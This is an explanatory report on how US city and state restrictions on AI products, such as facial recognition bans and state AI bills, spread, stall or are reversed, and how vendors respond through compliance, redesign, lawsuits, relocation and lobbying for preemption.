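# How Local and State Restrictions on AI Spread or Stall, and How Vendors Respond

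## How a restriction spreads, and what a vendor can do about it

American cities and states have banned or restricted a number of products that rely on artificial intelligence (AI) or similar software: face recognition, programs that recommend rents to landlords, cameras that read license plates, software that screens job applicants, chatbots and self-driving cars. Dozens of governments copied some of these rules. Other rules were never copied, and a few governments repealed what they had passed. Vendors, the companies that sell the products rather than the police forces, landlords and employers who use them, can respond in several ways to a rule they dislike. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where an unusual division of lawmaking power shapes nearly every case.

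### Who can make rules

Congress makes law for the whole country, and the fifty state legislatures for their own states. Counties, cities and towns sit below them and pass laws usually called ordinances. Silva and Wintemute (2026), in *Government Organization Summary Report*, counted 3,031 counties, 19,489 municipalities and 16,184 townships for the Census Bureau in 2025. Another 52,734 bodies, such as school districts and water districts, serve narrower purposes. A school district cannot regulate landlords, but it can decide which software its schools buy.

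States have lawmaking power in their own right, but the US Constitution does not mention local governments, so a city has only the power its state gives it. According to the National League of Cities' *Cities 101 Delegation of Power*, American courts long read those grants narrowly under Dillon's Rule, named after John F. Dillon, an Iowa judge who set it out in 1868. Under the rule, a city has only the powers that the state expressly gave it and those that such powers necessarily imply. Courts resolve any reasonable doubt about whether the state granted a power against the city. The US Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1907.

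Dillon's Rule required local officials to get permission from the state legislature, which often met only briefly every other year. In the early 1900s many states therefore adopted home rule, which lets cities or counties govern certain matters without asking each time. Each state sets its own limits on home rule, and courts keep reinterpreting them, so an ordinance that is lawful in one state may be void in another. A city is also usually on firmer legal ground when it tells its own police not to use a product than when it tells private landlords what software they may run, because in the first case it is managing its own staff.

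### Preemption

A state can override a city's rule even when the city has broad home rule, and federal law can override state law in the same way. This is called preemption. *Preemption* (Mermin, 2009), a primer for public health officials, gives the example of cell phone towers. Federal law invalidates state and local bans on them, so a town that blocks every other kind of building may still have to accept a tower.

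Mermin distinguishes two kinds of preemption with nearly opposite effects. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, states may not have weaker water standards than the federal ones, but they may have stricter ones, and many do. A federal ceiling sets a standard that states may not exceed. Under the federal pesticide law, a state could not require the word "poison" in red letters on a label unless the federal Environmental Protection Agency required exactly the same thing. The term "ceiling" is slightly misleading, since the pesticide law rules out weaker state labels as well as stronger ones.

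Businesses tend to want federal ceilings, while health and environmental advocates tend to want floors. Businesses usually argue that a "patchwork" of fifty different state laws would be too costly for a national company to follow. Mermin also records two replies to this, that lobbyists often raise the patchwork argument when only one or two states have acted, and that companies have coped for decades with differing state laws, as they do with differing foreign ones. The AI debate has the same split. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning policy institute, wants a federal floor. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a draft bill from two House members would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models.

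A federal statute can preempt state law even if its text doesn't mention preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, distinguishes express preemption, where the text of the law displaces state rules, from implied preemption, where a court infers it. A court may infer preemption because federal regulation fills a whole field, as with nuclear safety, or because a state law conflicts with a federal one. Congress can also write a savings clause, which protects named kinds of state law. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) notes that the Supreme Court does not let Congress simply forbid states to legislate in a field; Congress must also create a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there.

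States face fewer obstacles when they override their own cities. Since January 1, 2026, one sentence of Texas law has cancelled any local ordinance or rule on the use of AI systems. Other legislatures are trying to limit local regulation too. *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), by the Local Solutions Support Center, which campaigns against such laws, listed 12 bills in nine states as of late April 2026. Two were advancing and four had failed. Five of the 12 would create a "right to compute", which would set a very high legal bar for any local action that restricts AI. Most of the five follow a template bill from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council. An Illinois bill goes further and would expressly deny cities their home rule powers over the processing of personal data.

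### Four ways a rule travels

Political scientists use the term policy diffusion for cases where one government's choice of a policy changes the chance that another government adopts it. If two cities pass the same ordinance because each had its own local scandal, that isn't diffusion, since neither city influenced the other.

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate four causes of diffusion. They followed antismoking rules on government buildings, restaurants and young people's access to tobacco in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000. For each year, they estimated the odds that a city without a given kind of rule would pass one, controlling for income, education, the state's smoking rate and other local conditions. They use cities "learning" or "competing" as shorthand for what mayors, managers and council members do.

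Learning means that officials adopt a policy because they saw it work elsewhere. Shipan and Volden measured it by the share of a state's population already living under a local rule. When that share rose by ten percentage points, another city's odds of adopting a rule rose by 49 percent.

Economic competition can discourage a city from adopting a policy that would send business elsewhere. A council may hold back from a restaurant smoking ban, for example, if diners can eat in the next town instead. Shipan and Volden calculated the ratio of people living in nearby cities without the rule to the city's own population. A typical increase in this ratio (one standard deviation) was associated with a 33 percent drop in the odds of adoption. Competition can also speed a policy's spread when neighbors gain from having the same standard, as with infrastructure.

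Imitation is copying a government because of who it is, without much thought for the results, like a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. A city whose nearest larger neighbor had a rule was three times as likely to pass one. Much of this effect turned out to be learning, since the estimate fell by more than half when Shipan and Volden put all the mechanisms into one model. The remaining effect also faded quickly, shrinking by nearly half when they looked two years back.

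Coercion is pressure from a government with power over the adopter. Congress got states to lower speed limits and raise drinking ages by threatening to withhold highway money. In the smoking data, a state law that preempted local rules cut the odds of a local rule by 94 percent, by far the largest effect in the study. This effect held in both large and small cities. The effect of imitation disappeared at a population of about 1.2 million, and the effect of fear of competition disappeared at about 147,000.

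In a current attempt at coercion that resembles the highway threat, a presidential order directed the Department of Commerce to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 29 states that had enacted AI legislation by mid-2026, down from 39 at the same point in 2025. Federal pressure may explain part of the drop, but ten of the 21 states without a new law were still in session, and legislatures that passed an AI law in 2025 may have had less reason to pass another.

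Gilardi (2016) describes a consensus among diffusion scholars on only three mechanisms, which leaves out coercion and calls imitation emulation. For AI rules, the harder problem is measuring learning. Shipan and Volden used the number of people already living under a rule as a measure of officials' opportunity to learn, and did not observe what officials learned. They defended this choice because antismoking laws proved effective and cities seldom repealed them, and conceded that without such evidence it would be harder to tell what cities learn from one another. Few AI restrictions have a comparable record of results, so a map of which cities adopted one cannot show whether officials learned or merely copied. Telling the two apart requires hearings, memos and the text of the bills. Shipan and Volden also traced influence only within states, so their study cannot settle whether a ban in California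 influences a council in Massachusetts.

### Spreading, stalling and reversal

When a policy spreads well, the number of adopters tends to follow an S-curve, with a few leaders, then a rush, then a few laggards. A policy has stalled if the rush never comes, but it is easy to conclude this too early. In the smoking data, a city without a given rule passed one in only about 1.5 percent of years, yet those rules eventually became common. Two or three years without new adoptions are therefore weak evidence that a local ordinance has stalled. Bills that legislators voted down or a governor vetoed are stronger evidence.

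Vermont's law on genetically modified food, which Fu and Phillips-Robins recount, shows that a restriction can look stalled if one counts only the laws in force. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on such food, and no other state had a requirement in force. But Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect once enough other states joined them, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that barred state labeling rules and replaced them with a much weaker standard.

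Reversal means that a government repeals, weakens or postpones its own rule. Preemption also ends a rule, but the officials who passed it may still support it, as in Vermont. Reversals can spread too. Gilardi notes that researchers can study the abandonment of policies as diffusion, and a council that learns from a neighbor's ordinance can also learn from its repeal.

Rules also move upward, from cities to states. Shipan and Volden's *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006) proposes that local laws may either build momentum for a state law, like a snowball, or relieve the demand for one, like a pressure valve. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*, Shipan found that local policies rise to the state level where the legislature is professional and health advocacy networks are strong. Advocates who expect to lose at the state level may concentrate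 on cities instead. Shipan and Volden's 2008 results fit that pattern, though they don't call it proof. Even preemption can set off a burst of local lawmaking if it comes with a delay. North Carolina gave its localities three months to pass smoking rules before a preemption law took effect, and they passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before.

### What a vendor can do

A restriction may apply to the vendor or only to its customers. For example, a law may require a company to get consent before it collects face scans. An ordinance that forbids police to use face recognition places no duties on the vendor, but the vendor loses a customer. Vendors have seven main responses, and a company may well use several at once, such as obeying a law while suing to overturn it.

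A vendor's first option is to apply the strictest rule to all customers. The same safeguards, notices or contract terms would then appear in places that never required them, at about the time the rule took effect. One state's law can become a national standard this way. But companies can also follow different rules in different places. After California set its own limits on car emissions, manufacturers adapted to two standards, one for California and one for the rest of the country, though Fu and Phillips-Robins judge that the industry could not handle more.

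A vendor can redesign its product so that it meets the rule or falls outside it. Signs of a redesign are a removed feature, a new data source, a setting that varies by address, or a new description of what the product does. Someone has to compare the new version with the legal definition. If a rule covers only software that uses confidential data, a vendor can switch to public data and keep giving customers much the same advice.

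A vendor can also stop selling in the restricted place. Its terms of service would exclude residents, its website would block them, and its local contracts would lapse with no matching growth in neighboring places. Courts do not always expect a company to take this option. Adkins and colleagues report that the Supreme Court has found it "impossible" to obey both a federal and a state law even where the company could have avoided any violation by not selling the product.

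Relocation, in which a vendor moves its sales, testing or operations to a less restricted place because of the rule, is a larger claim. People make it far more often than they support it with evidence. That evidence would be a fall in activity in one place and a rise in another after the rule passed, beyond what earlier trends would predict, along with permits, leases or company statements that tie the move to the rule. A prediction that companies will leave is not enough. In Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025), Kouri Marshall of the trade group Chamber of Progress says that lawmakers should be "inviting innovation, not driving it away from the state". Such a warning shows what an industry wants legislators to fear. It is also an attempt to trigger the economic competition that Shipan and Volden measured, and it can influence a council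 whether or not any company would leave.

Sometimes a vendor stays in a restricted place by selling to a buyer that the rule does not cover. For example, a city may bar its police from running license plate cameras, but a homeowners' association in the city may buy the same cameras, or a county sheriff may run searches for the city. Evidence of this includes contracts in another buyer's name, data-sharing agreements, and logs of searches that one agency made for another.

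Lawsuits are the easiest response to see because they leave a public docket. The complaint contains the vendor's legal theory, such as that federal law preempts the rule or that the rule violates the company's free speech rights. A judge may block the rule, or officials may agree to narrow it or not to enforce it. The plaintiff is often a trade association, so a company may be involved even if the complaint doesn't name it.

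The last response is to ask a higher level of government to preempt the restrictions. The signs are lobbying disclosures, testimony, model bills and timing, since companies tend to ask once several governments have acted. Food manufacturers lobbied Congress to preempt state nutrition labels in the late 1980s, when many states were considering their own. Carmakers opposed California's emissions rules, then argued that California was a special case, and asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider rules too. Tobacco companies persuaded state legislatures to preempt city rules. In AI, Bloomberg Government reported in August 2025 that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules after five states had passed significant laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports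 that policy analysts described the lobbying as increasing.

Vendor replacement can look like one of these responses, but the buyer makes the decision. A city cancels its contract with one camera company and signs with another that sells a similar product. The first company may simply have lost the account. For residents, the result is much the same as a change of customer, because the cameras stay up. A new purchase for the same purpose soon after the cancellation is a sign of replacement. A count of cancelled contracts will overstate the retreat from a technology unless it accounts for what each city bought next.

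## What studies of state AI bills show about copying

Researchers have two main ways to study whether governments copy one another. They can estimate whether a state becomes more likely to adopt a policy in a given year after neighboring states adopt it, or they can compare the wording of bills. Each method can detect copying that the other misses. Comparing wording misses cases where a legislature takes up a neighbor's idea in its own words, while studying adoptions misses copied bills that die in committee.

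### The yearly chance of adoption

Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, brought event history analysis to the study of state policy. Some scholars at the time thought states adopted new policies because of their own politics, economy and population, and others thought states did so because nearby states had. Berry and Berry combined the two explanations in one model of when states set up lotteries.

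The data for such a model have one row for each state in each year. A state stays in the data until the year it adopts the policy and then drops out, because it can no longer adopt for the first time. A common formula for the chance of adoption is:

p(i,t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b × N(i,t−1) + c × X(i,t)

- p(i,t) is the chance that state i adopts the policy in year t, if it has not already done so.
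- N(i,t−1) is 1 if a state bordering state i had adopted the policy by the end of the previous year, and 0 if none had.
- X(i,t) is a trait of the state itself in year t, such as its income or unemployment rate. Real models include many traits, each with its own c.
- a sets the baseline chance. b and c, which the researcher estimates from the data, measure how much neighbors and traits matter.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. This form of the equation keeps the chance between 0 and 1.

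If b is clearly above zero, states are more likely to adopt after a neighbor has. In an invented example, a state's own traits put z at −3.5 when no neighbor has adopted, so its chance of adopting that year is about 2.9 percent. If b is 0.7 and a neighbor has adopted, z rises to −2.8 and the chance to about 5.7 percent. Shipan and Volden's figures for smoking rules come from a model of this type.

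*A Discrete Time Hazard Model of Lottery Adoption* (Caudill, Ford and Mixon, 1995) found that a state was more likely to adopt a lottery if a bordering state already had one. Legislators have a strong reason to watch neighboring states' lotteries, since residents can drive across the state line to buy tickets. Few AI rules give them a similar reason.

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, applied the method to 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. Adoption by neighboring states or by states with similar politics made no significant difference to whether a state introduced AI bills or passed AI laws. States were less likely to legislate when unemployment or inflation was high, perhaps because lawmakers feared that voters saw AI as a threat to jobs.

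This is weak evidence that neighbors don't matter. The model had 15 explanatory variables and at most 27 laws to explain, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also treated all AI laws as the same policy. A Utah law that set up a partnership between universities and companies counted the same as a law that restricts companies, although a legislator who copies one has no particular reason to copy the other.

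UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports the opposite in preliminary results, finding that enactments in neighboring states significantly predict a state's own. This may be because the studies cover different periods. Parinandi and colleagues' data end in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and state legislatures took up AI in large numbers. Having more laws to study makes a real neighbor effect easier to detect, but it also makes a false one more likely to appear if neighboring states are alike in ways the model leaves out.

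### Comparing the wording of bills

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a report that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University released in January 2026, compared bills with templates sentence by sentence, using only sentences of at least ten words. A program scored the similarity of each pair based on the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one sentence into the other. A score of at least 80 percent was a match, and a bill was "highly similar" to a template if it matched at least ten of the template's sentences.

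Here are two invented clauses, the first from a template and the second from a bill:

- "A deployer shall notify each applicant before using an automated decision tool to evaluate the applicant."
- "An employer shall notify each applicant before using an automated decision tool to rank the applicant."

Each clause has 16 words. The program counts characters, but this example counts words because they are easier to follow. Turning the first clause into the second means deleting three words ("A", "deployer" and "evaluate") and inserting three others, or six changes among the 32 words in both clauses. The score is 1 − 6/32, or 81 percent, just enough for a match.

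Two clauses with a high score can have different effects. If a legislator changed "shall" to "may" in the first clause, it would still score 94 percent against the original, but it would no longer require notice. A clause can also impose nearly the same duty as the template without sharing any words with it, as in "No company may screen job candidates with software unless it has first told them so."

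### Acting alike without influence

Similar places may adopt similar laws without influencing each other, which is the main difficulty in studying diffusion. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, studied 385 AI bills that the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, tracked for the 2025 sessions. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions associated with an outcome instead of estimating each condition's separate effect. Two combinations were associated with many AI bills: a young population with a Democratic-leaning electorate, and high income with a Democratic governor. States with few bills tended to have a Republican-leaning electorate, an older and poorer population, or an older population and a Republican governor.

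New York, New Jersey, Connecticut and Massachusetts all fit at least one of the two high-activity combinations. This cluster of northeastern states could appear whether policy spread across their borders or each state acted independently. Denford and colleagues did not include neighbors' adoptions among their conditions, so their study can show which kinds of states act but not whether states copy one another.

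Shared events cause the same problem. ChatGPT reached every state at once in late 2022, and legislators in many of them might have responded in the same year without copying one another. Event history models deal with part of this by including the state's own traits and using the neighbor's adoption from the year before, but they can adjust only for measured traits.

Long passages of identical wording are much less likely to be a coincidence, but two drafters may both have worked from a third text, such as a federal statute or a model bill. The political scientist Jansa used text similarity scores to distinguish states that emulated other states from states that emulated an interest group's model bill. For example, suppose Indiana's legislators amend a model bill, and a similar bill then appears in Ohio. The Ohio drafter probably worked from Indiana's version if the bill contains Indiana's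 amendments, or directly from the model if it has the model's original wording in those places.

### Testing whether a ban moved a vendor's sales

Claims that a ban moves sales elsewhere have the same problem. If a city bans its police from buying a product and the vendor then signs more contracts in nearby towns, the sales may have moved there, or the product may have been selling better everywhere.

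To separate the two, a researcher could match each nearby town with a town far from any ban that has a similar population, police budget and record of past purchases. The estimate of relocation, R, is the change in new contracts near the ban minus the change in the matched towns. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | New contracts, two years before the ban | New contracts, two years after | Change |
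|---|---|---|---|
| 100 towns near the ban | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| 100 matched towns elsewhere | 10 | 14 | +4 |

The nearby towns had six extra contracts after the ban, but the matched towns suggest that four of those would have come anyway, so R is 2. A difference that small could easily be chance. If contracts arrive independently and at random, the standard error of R, its typical random variation, is roughly the square root of the sum of the four counts, which here is √50, or about 7. The nearby towns would have needed about 30 new contracts after the ban to make chance an unlikely explanation, since R would then be 16 with a standard error of 8. A single city's ban will seldom produce numbers that large, so a convincing test would have to pool several bans.

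The test assumes that the two groups of towns would have changed alike without the ban, and a researcher can check whether they did in earlier years. If nearby councils copy the ban, contracts there will fall even as the vendor tries to make up its lost sales, which can hide relocation. Some new contracts may reflect a change of customer, so the researcher has to look at who bought the product and for whom. A vendor with a national sales staff may also make up its losses in another state, and some of those sales would then go to the matched towns and make R too small. The studies of state AI bills track legislation, not sales, so they cannot show whether any vendor relocated sales.

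### How much text crosses state lines

Pham and colleagues collected 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Of these, 240 came from Congress and the rest from the states and Washington, D.C. The researchers searched them for the text of three model bills. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group, released one in December 2023. Workday, which sells human resources software, reportedly wrote and promoted another. The American Legislative Exchange Council finished the third in August 2024.

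Twelve bills were highly similar to the Lawyers' Committee's model, nine to Workday's and four to the Council's, for a total of at most 25 bills, or 1.4 percent of the sample. The method did work on a known case, matching the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 almost sentence for sentence with the Lawyers' Committee's model and showing that the sponsors had dropped the section on data security.

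The dates make it hard to tell who copied whom. Four of the 12 bills that resemble the Lawyers' Committee's model date from 2023, but the group didn't release the model until that December. Three bills from 2023 resemble Workday's model, which became public when the news site The Record published it in March 2024. Pham and colleagues say they don't know whether Workday had already given its text to legislators or had borrowed from those bills.

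Workday's count fell from five bills in 2024 to one in the first months of 2025. The shorter period for 2025 probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because the Lawyers' Committee's count rose from three to five over the same time. Pham and colleagues think press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed. If they are right, a vendor's model bill can become less attractive to legislators when the vendor is exposed as its author.

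The 1.4 percent figure is a low estimate of copying overall, since Pham and colleagues looked for only three templates and did not compare every bill with every other. They also cut the 245 longest bills to the passages around AI terms, keeping an average of 23 percent of the text. A bill that borrowed only a few definitions would not reach ten matching sentences.

*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a paper for an April 2026 political science conference, analyzes more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Copying between states was rare and mostly limited to definitions, while repetition within a state was common. Kim, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a 2025 dissertation at Georgia Tech, reports similar patterns from a sample of the same size and period, so the two are probably not independent evidence. Kim found that legislators often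 reintroduced a bill in a later session or filed near-duplicates in the same one. Bills in different states often used similar rhetoric, but reuse of text from another state's earlier session was limited.

These results are consistent with Pham and colleagues' statement that bills "often copy language from other bills or model bills", because much of that copying can happen inside one legislature. They also mean that a large number of similar bills is poor evidence that a policy is spreading between states. A proposal that fails in New York and is reintroduced the next year adds to the national total without reaching a new state.

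Copying a definition can still matter a lot, because definitions determine which products and companies a law covers. If two states defined an automated decision tool in the same words but imposed different duties on its users, a vendor could check once whether its product falls under both laws, though it would need two ways of complying. Most of the bills in these samples were written before companion chatbots became a main concern in the 2025–26 sessions, so the finding that copying is rare may not hold for bills about them.

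### Which bills pass, and what they do

Counts of AI bills also combine bills that restrict a technology with bills that do little. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, searched about 1.45 million state bills with a keyword system and identified 3,124 about AI. A language model then sorted them into three groups, and people checked its work. Regulatory bills made up 61.7 percent. One in four was purely procedural, setting up a task force, a study or a report without creating substantive policy. Most of the remainder promoted AI.

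Pham and colleagues used different keywords and sorted bills differently, and found that roughly 30 percent of their bills concerned task forces. The two studies' estimates are close enough to suggest that about a quarter of the apparent activity would not require vendors to change anything. Procedural bills are also easy to copy, so a neighbor effect in a model that counts all AI laws might reflect only states copying each other's study commissions.

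Some kinds of state AI bills pass much more often than others. A second Brookings study, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), followed 386 bills up to October 20, 2025. Of the 114 bills on "responsible governance", 44 had passed, or 38.6 percent. Bills on transparency and trust, such as those on deepfakes and chatbots, passed 15.5 percent of the time, and bills to protect individuals passed least often. Denford and colleagues suspect that governance bills meet little ideological resistance, while protections force legislators to choose between interests, such as those of health insurers and the people they insure. Many of the bills were still active, so these rates could change.

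Richer and more educated states had more failed bills and higher failure rates. Denford and colleagues suggest that these states attempt more ambitious bills, which draw more objections. Kim used a different method, a regression on whether each bill passed, and also found that bills were less likely to pass in states with larger economies and more educated populations. Bills were more likely to pass if they had more co-sponsors or if their sponsors were politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor.

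Parinandi and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found that states with larger economies were somewhat more likely to adopt AI laws. The results probably differ because Kim estimated the chance that a given bill passes, while Parinandi and colleagues estimated the chance that a state passes at least one. For example, a state that passes five of 100 bills counts as an adopter but adds 95 failures to Kim's data, whereas a state whose only bill fails counts as a non-adopter but adds just one failure.

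Counting enacted laws also changes which states look like leaders. UC Davis reports that Texas, Maryland and Georgia passed the most over five years, 43 in total. Denford and colleagues' first study measured bills introduced, so its most active states were mostly Democratic. Republican states that introduce few bills may still pass a fair number. Enacted laws matter most to vendors, but failed bills show where the next restriction may come from.

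### School guidance, where copying is easy to see

State education departments have borrowed more openly than legislatures. In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined the advice on AI that 35 states and Puerto Rico gave schools. This guidance has no force of law, so a department can publish it without a vote. Memon and colleagues recorded every outside source the 36 documents cited, then read each passage that mentioned another state to see how the writers had used the reference.

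The documents cited 328 different sources, two-thirds of them in only one document. Twenty-one states cited at least one other state, for a total of 61 citations. In 53 of these, the document only listed the other state's work in a footnote, bibliography or set of resources. In the other eight, the state adopted something specific and acknowledged the source. North Carolina and Ohio, for example, built on Washington's model for how students may use AI.

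TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative that publishes a template for school guidance, had a much larger influence. Twenty-eight of the 36 documents cited it. Wyoming reproduced the template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Memon and colleagues compared each document with TeachAI's text and found 88 nearly identical sentences. Counting citations alone would have missed much of that copying.

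Memon and colleagues found that states in the same region were no more likely to cite the same sources than states far apart, and that the share of Democratic legislators had no significant relation to the topics that the guidance covered. Denford and colleagues found that party and wealth mattered a lot for how much states legislated, whereas Memon and colleagues compared the content of guidance among states that had already issued some. Party may influence whether a state acts but have much less influence on what a short-staffed agency writes once it must produce a document.

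States that published early have an advantage in this citation count because other states have had longer to cite them, and Memon and colleagues did not adjust for this. The paper discloses that Memon also co-wrote the guidance of Washington, one of the most cited states. Neither point affects the evidence of near-verbatim use of TeachAI's text.

### The "California effect"

*Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) uses "California effect" to mean that laws in California ripple to other states. Companies might apply California's rules to all their customers, or legislators elsewhere might copy California's text. Only the second possibility concerns bills. Pham and colleagues cite scholars who expect the effect in AI, but their study did not test it, because none of the three templates they searched for was a California law.

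The other evidence gives the claim little support. In the conference paper's sample, states rarely copied from any other state. Oregon was the first state to issue school guidance, and California followed a month later, in September 2023. Only four other states cite California's guidance, while Oregon's, North Carolina's and Washington's are among the most cited. California is also not among the ten states that passed the most AI laws, according to UC Davis, but this matters less because a single law can be influential.

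The best evidence of copying comes from rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. California and New York had already passed laws on the safety practices of frontier developers when Illinois passed its own in July 2026. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the third part of what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set. But Illinois also requires an independent audit of developers' safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction does.

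State laws on frontier AI may also be similar because each state wrote the same industry practice into law, even if none looked at another's statute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI bills through June 2026, found that the strictest versions failed and that the more modest ones, which mirror what the companies already did, became law. Jansa's approach could distinguish this explanation from copying by checking whether New York and Illinois share wording with California that does not appear in the companies' own safety policies. Neither the ACLU and Brown study nor the conference paper could have done this for all three states, because both samples end before Illinois acted.

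## City bans on police facial recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition, software that matches a photo of a face against a database of known faces. Three years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, counted at least 16 more cities and counties with a ban, nearly all passed by the end of 2020. Since then, the bans have hardly spread. New Orleans and the state of Virginia reversed theirs, and police in some cities that kept a ban continued to get face matches from other agencies.

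### Two waves

These are the 17 places on EFF's list, by the month of the vote:

| Vote | Place |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | San Francisco, California |
| June 2019 | Somerville, Massachusetts |
| July 2019 | Oakland, California |
| October 2019 | Berkeley, California |
| December 2019 | Brookline and Northampton, Massachusetts |
| January 2020 | Cambridge, Massachusetts |
| February 2020 | Springfield, Massachusetts |
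| June 2020 | Santa Cruz, California; Boston, Massachusetts |
| August 2020 | Portland, Maine |
| September 2020 | Portland, Oregon; Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania |
| December 2020 | Madison, Wisconsin; New Orleans, Louisiana |
| February 2021 | Minneapolis, Minnesota |
| June 2021 | King County, Washington |

The first eight cities to ban police facial recognition are all in California or Massachusetts. The other nine voted for bans in the year or so after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, and seven of those are in other states. The early bans look like nearby cities influencing each other, as Shipan and Volden found for smoking rules, while the later ones look more like many cities responding to one event. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* links several bans to the protests and calls for police reform that followed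 the murder.

Nearby councils had help from organizers who worked in several cities at once. In 2016 the ACLU published a model ordinance called Community Control Over Police Surveillance. It requires police to get the council's approval, after a public hearing, before they buy or use a new surveillance technology. Police must then report on its use each year. The ordinance does not ban any technology outright.

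Oakland adopted an ordinance requiring approval for surveillance technology in 2018, after several years of pressure from Oakland Privacy, a local group formed to fight a planned surveillance center at the city's port. Brian Hofer, who chaired the city's privacy commission, worked to spread such rules to other cities through a group called Secure Justice, and helped write San Francisco's ordinance. San Francisco combined the approval process with a ban on face recognition, and two months later Oakland added the ban to its own ordinance. Berkeley and Cambridge also added bans to their existing approval ordinances. The ACLU of Massachusetts began campaigning for local bans in June 2019.

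Council members who voted in 2019 or 2020 could not learn much from the results of earlier bans, because none had been in force long enough. They could see that a ban was politically possible, and they could borrow its text. EFF found that many of the bans follow Boston's definition of face surveillance, which starts with "an automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying" a person. Activists had promoted this definition for bans. After New Orleans lifted its ban, its police department, which wanted to use the technology, put nearly the same definition in a draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*. Changing five words turns one definition into the other, so they are 91 percent similar on a word-counting version of the scale that Pham and colleagues used for state bills.

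### How many bans remain

EFF's list of 17 places in nine states is not comprehensive, and it still includes New Orleans. In 2024 the Security Industry Association, a trade group for companies that sell security equipment, counted 21 cities or counties in 11 states, plus the state of Vermont, according to Biometric Update. Adding Austin, Texas, and Jackson, Mississippi, which EFF leaves out, would also bring EFF's list to 11 states, so the trade group's 21 probably includes New Orleans too. Excluding New Orleans leaves about 20 local bans in force.

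Austin's ban may have ended in January 2026, without a council vote, when a Texas law overriding local AI rules took effect. It is unclear whether that law covers a city's instructions to its own police.

### Why the spread slowed

Dave (2022), a Reuters reporter, wrote that a surge in crime and heavier lobbying by developers of the technology were threatening bans. New proposals were meeting resistance in places including New York, Colorado and West Lafayette, Indiana. Crime is a good explanation for New Orleans, where the police chief and the mayor both cited it. It is a weaker explanation for the country as a whole, because homicides jumped nationwide in 2020, the year nine of the 17 places passed their bans. The rise in crime may have taken a year or two to change what council members thought voters wanted, or the protests of 2020 may have outweighed it for a time.

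Two other causes are likely. Most of the places on the list are strongly Democratic and several had active privacy groups, so organizers may have run short of receptive councils. States also began to write their own rules, which usually allow some police use. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro 2025), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, lists Maryland, Montana, Virginia, Utah, Maine and Vermont as states that ban indiscriminate live face recognition, in which cameras scan everyone who passes. Such laws can weaken demand for stricter local ones.

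Cities are still adopting the ACLU's other idea, council approval. WAND's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations* reports that Urbana, Illinois, adopted an ordinance in August 2026 that requires the council to approve new police technology and databases. Face recognition has become somewhat less urgent for councils whose police do not have it. According to Maui Now's *Maui Council panel advances license plate reader bill* (2026), a Maui Council committee voted 7 to 1 in September 2026 for safeguards on license plate readers and postponed a separate bill on face recognition, which Maui's police had not deployed.

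Some cities have held back from using live face recognition without passing an ordinance, so a count of bans leaves them out. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, notes that Chicago and Detroit invested in the technology but never turned it on after they realized how much opposition it would cause.

### New Orleans lifts its ban

New Orleans passed its ban in December 2020 after a year of delays. A month earlier, The Lens had revealed that police were using face recognition, which they had denied for years (*New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, 2020). The ban lasted 19 months. Dave reports that homicides had risen 67 percent over two years, compared with the previous two, and that police superintendent Shaun Ferguson asked the council to repeal the ban.

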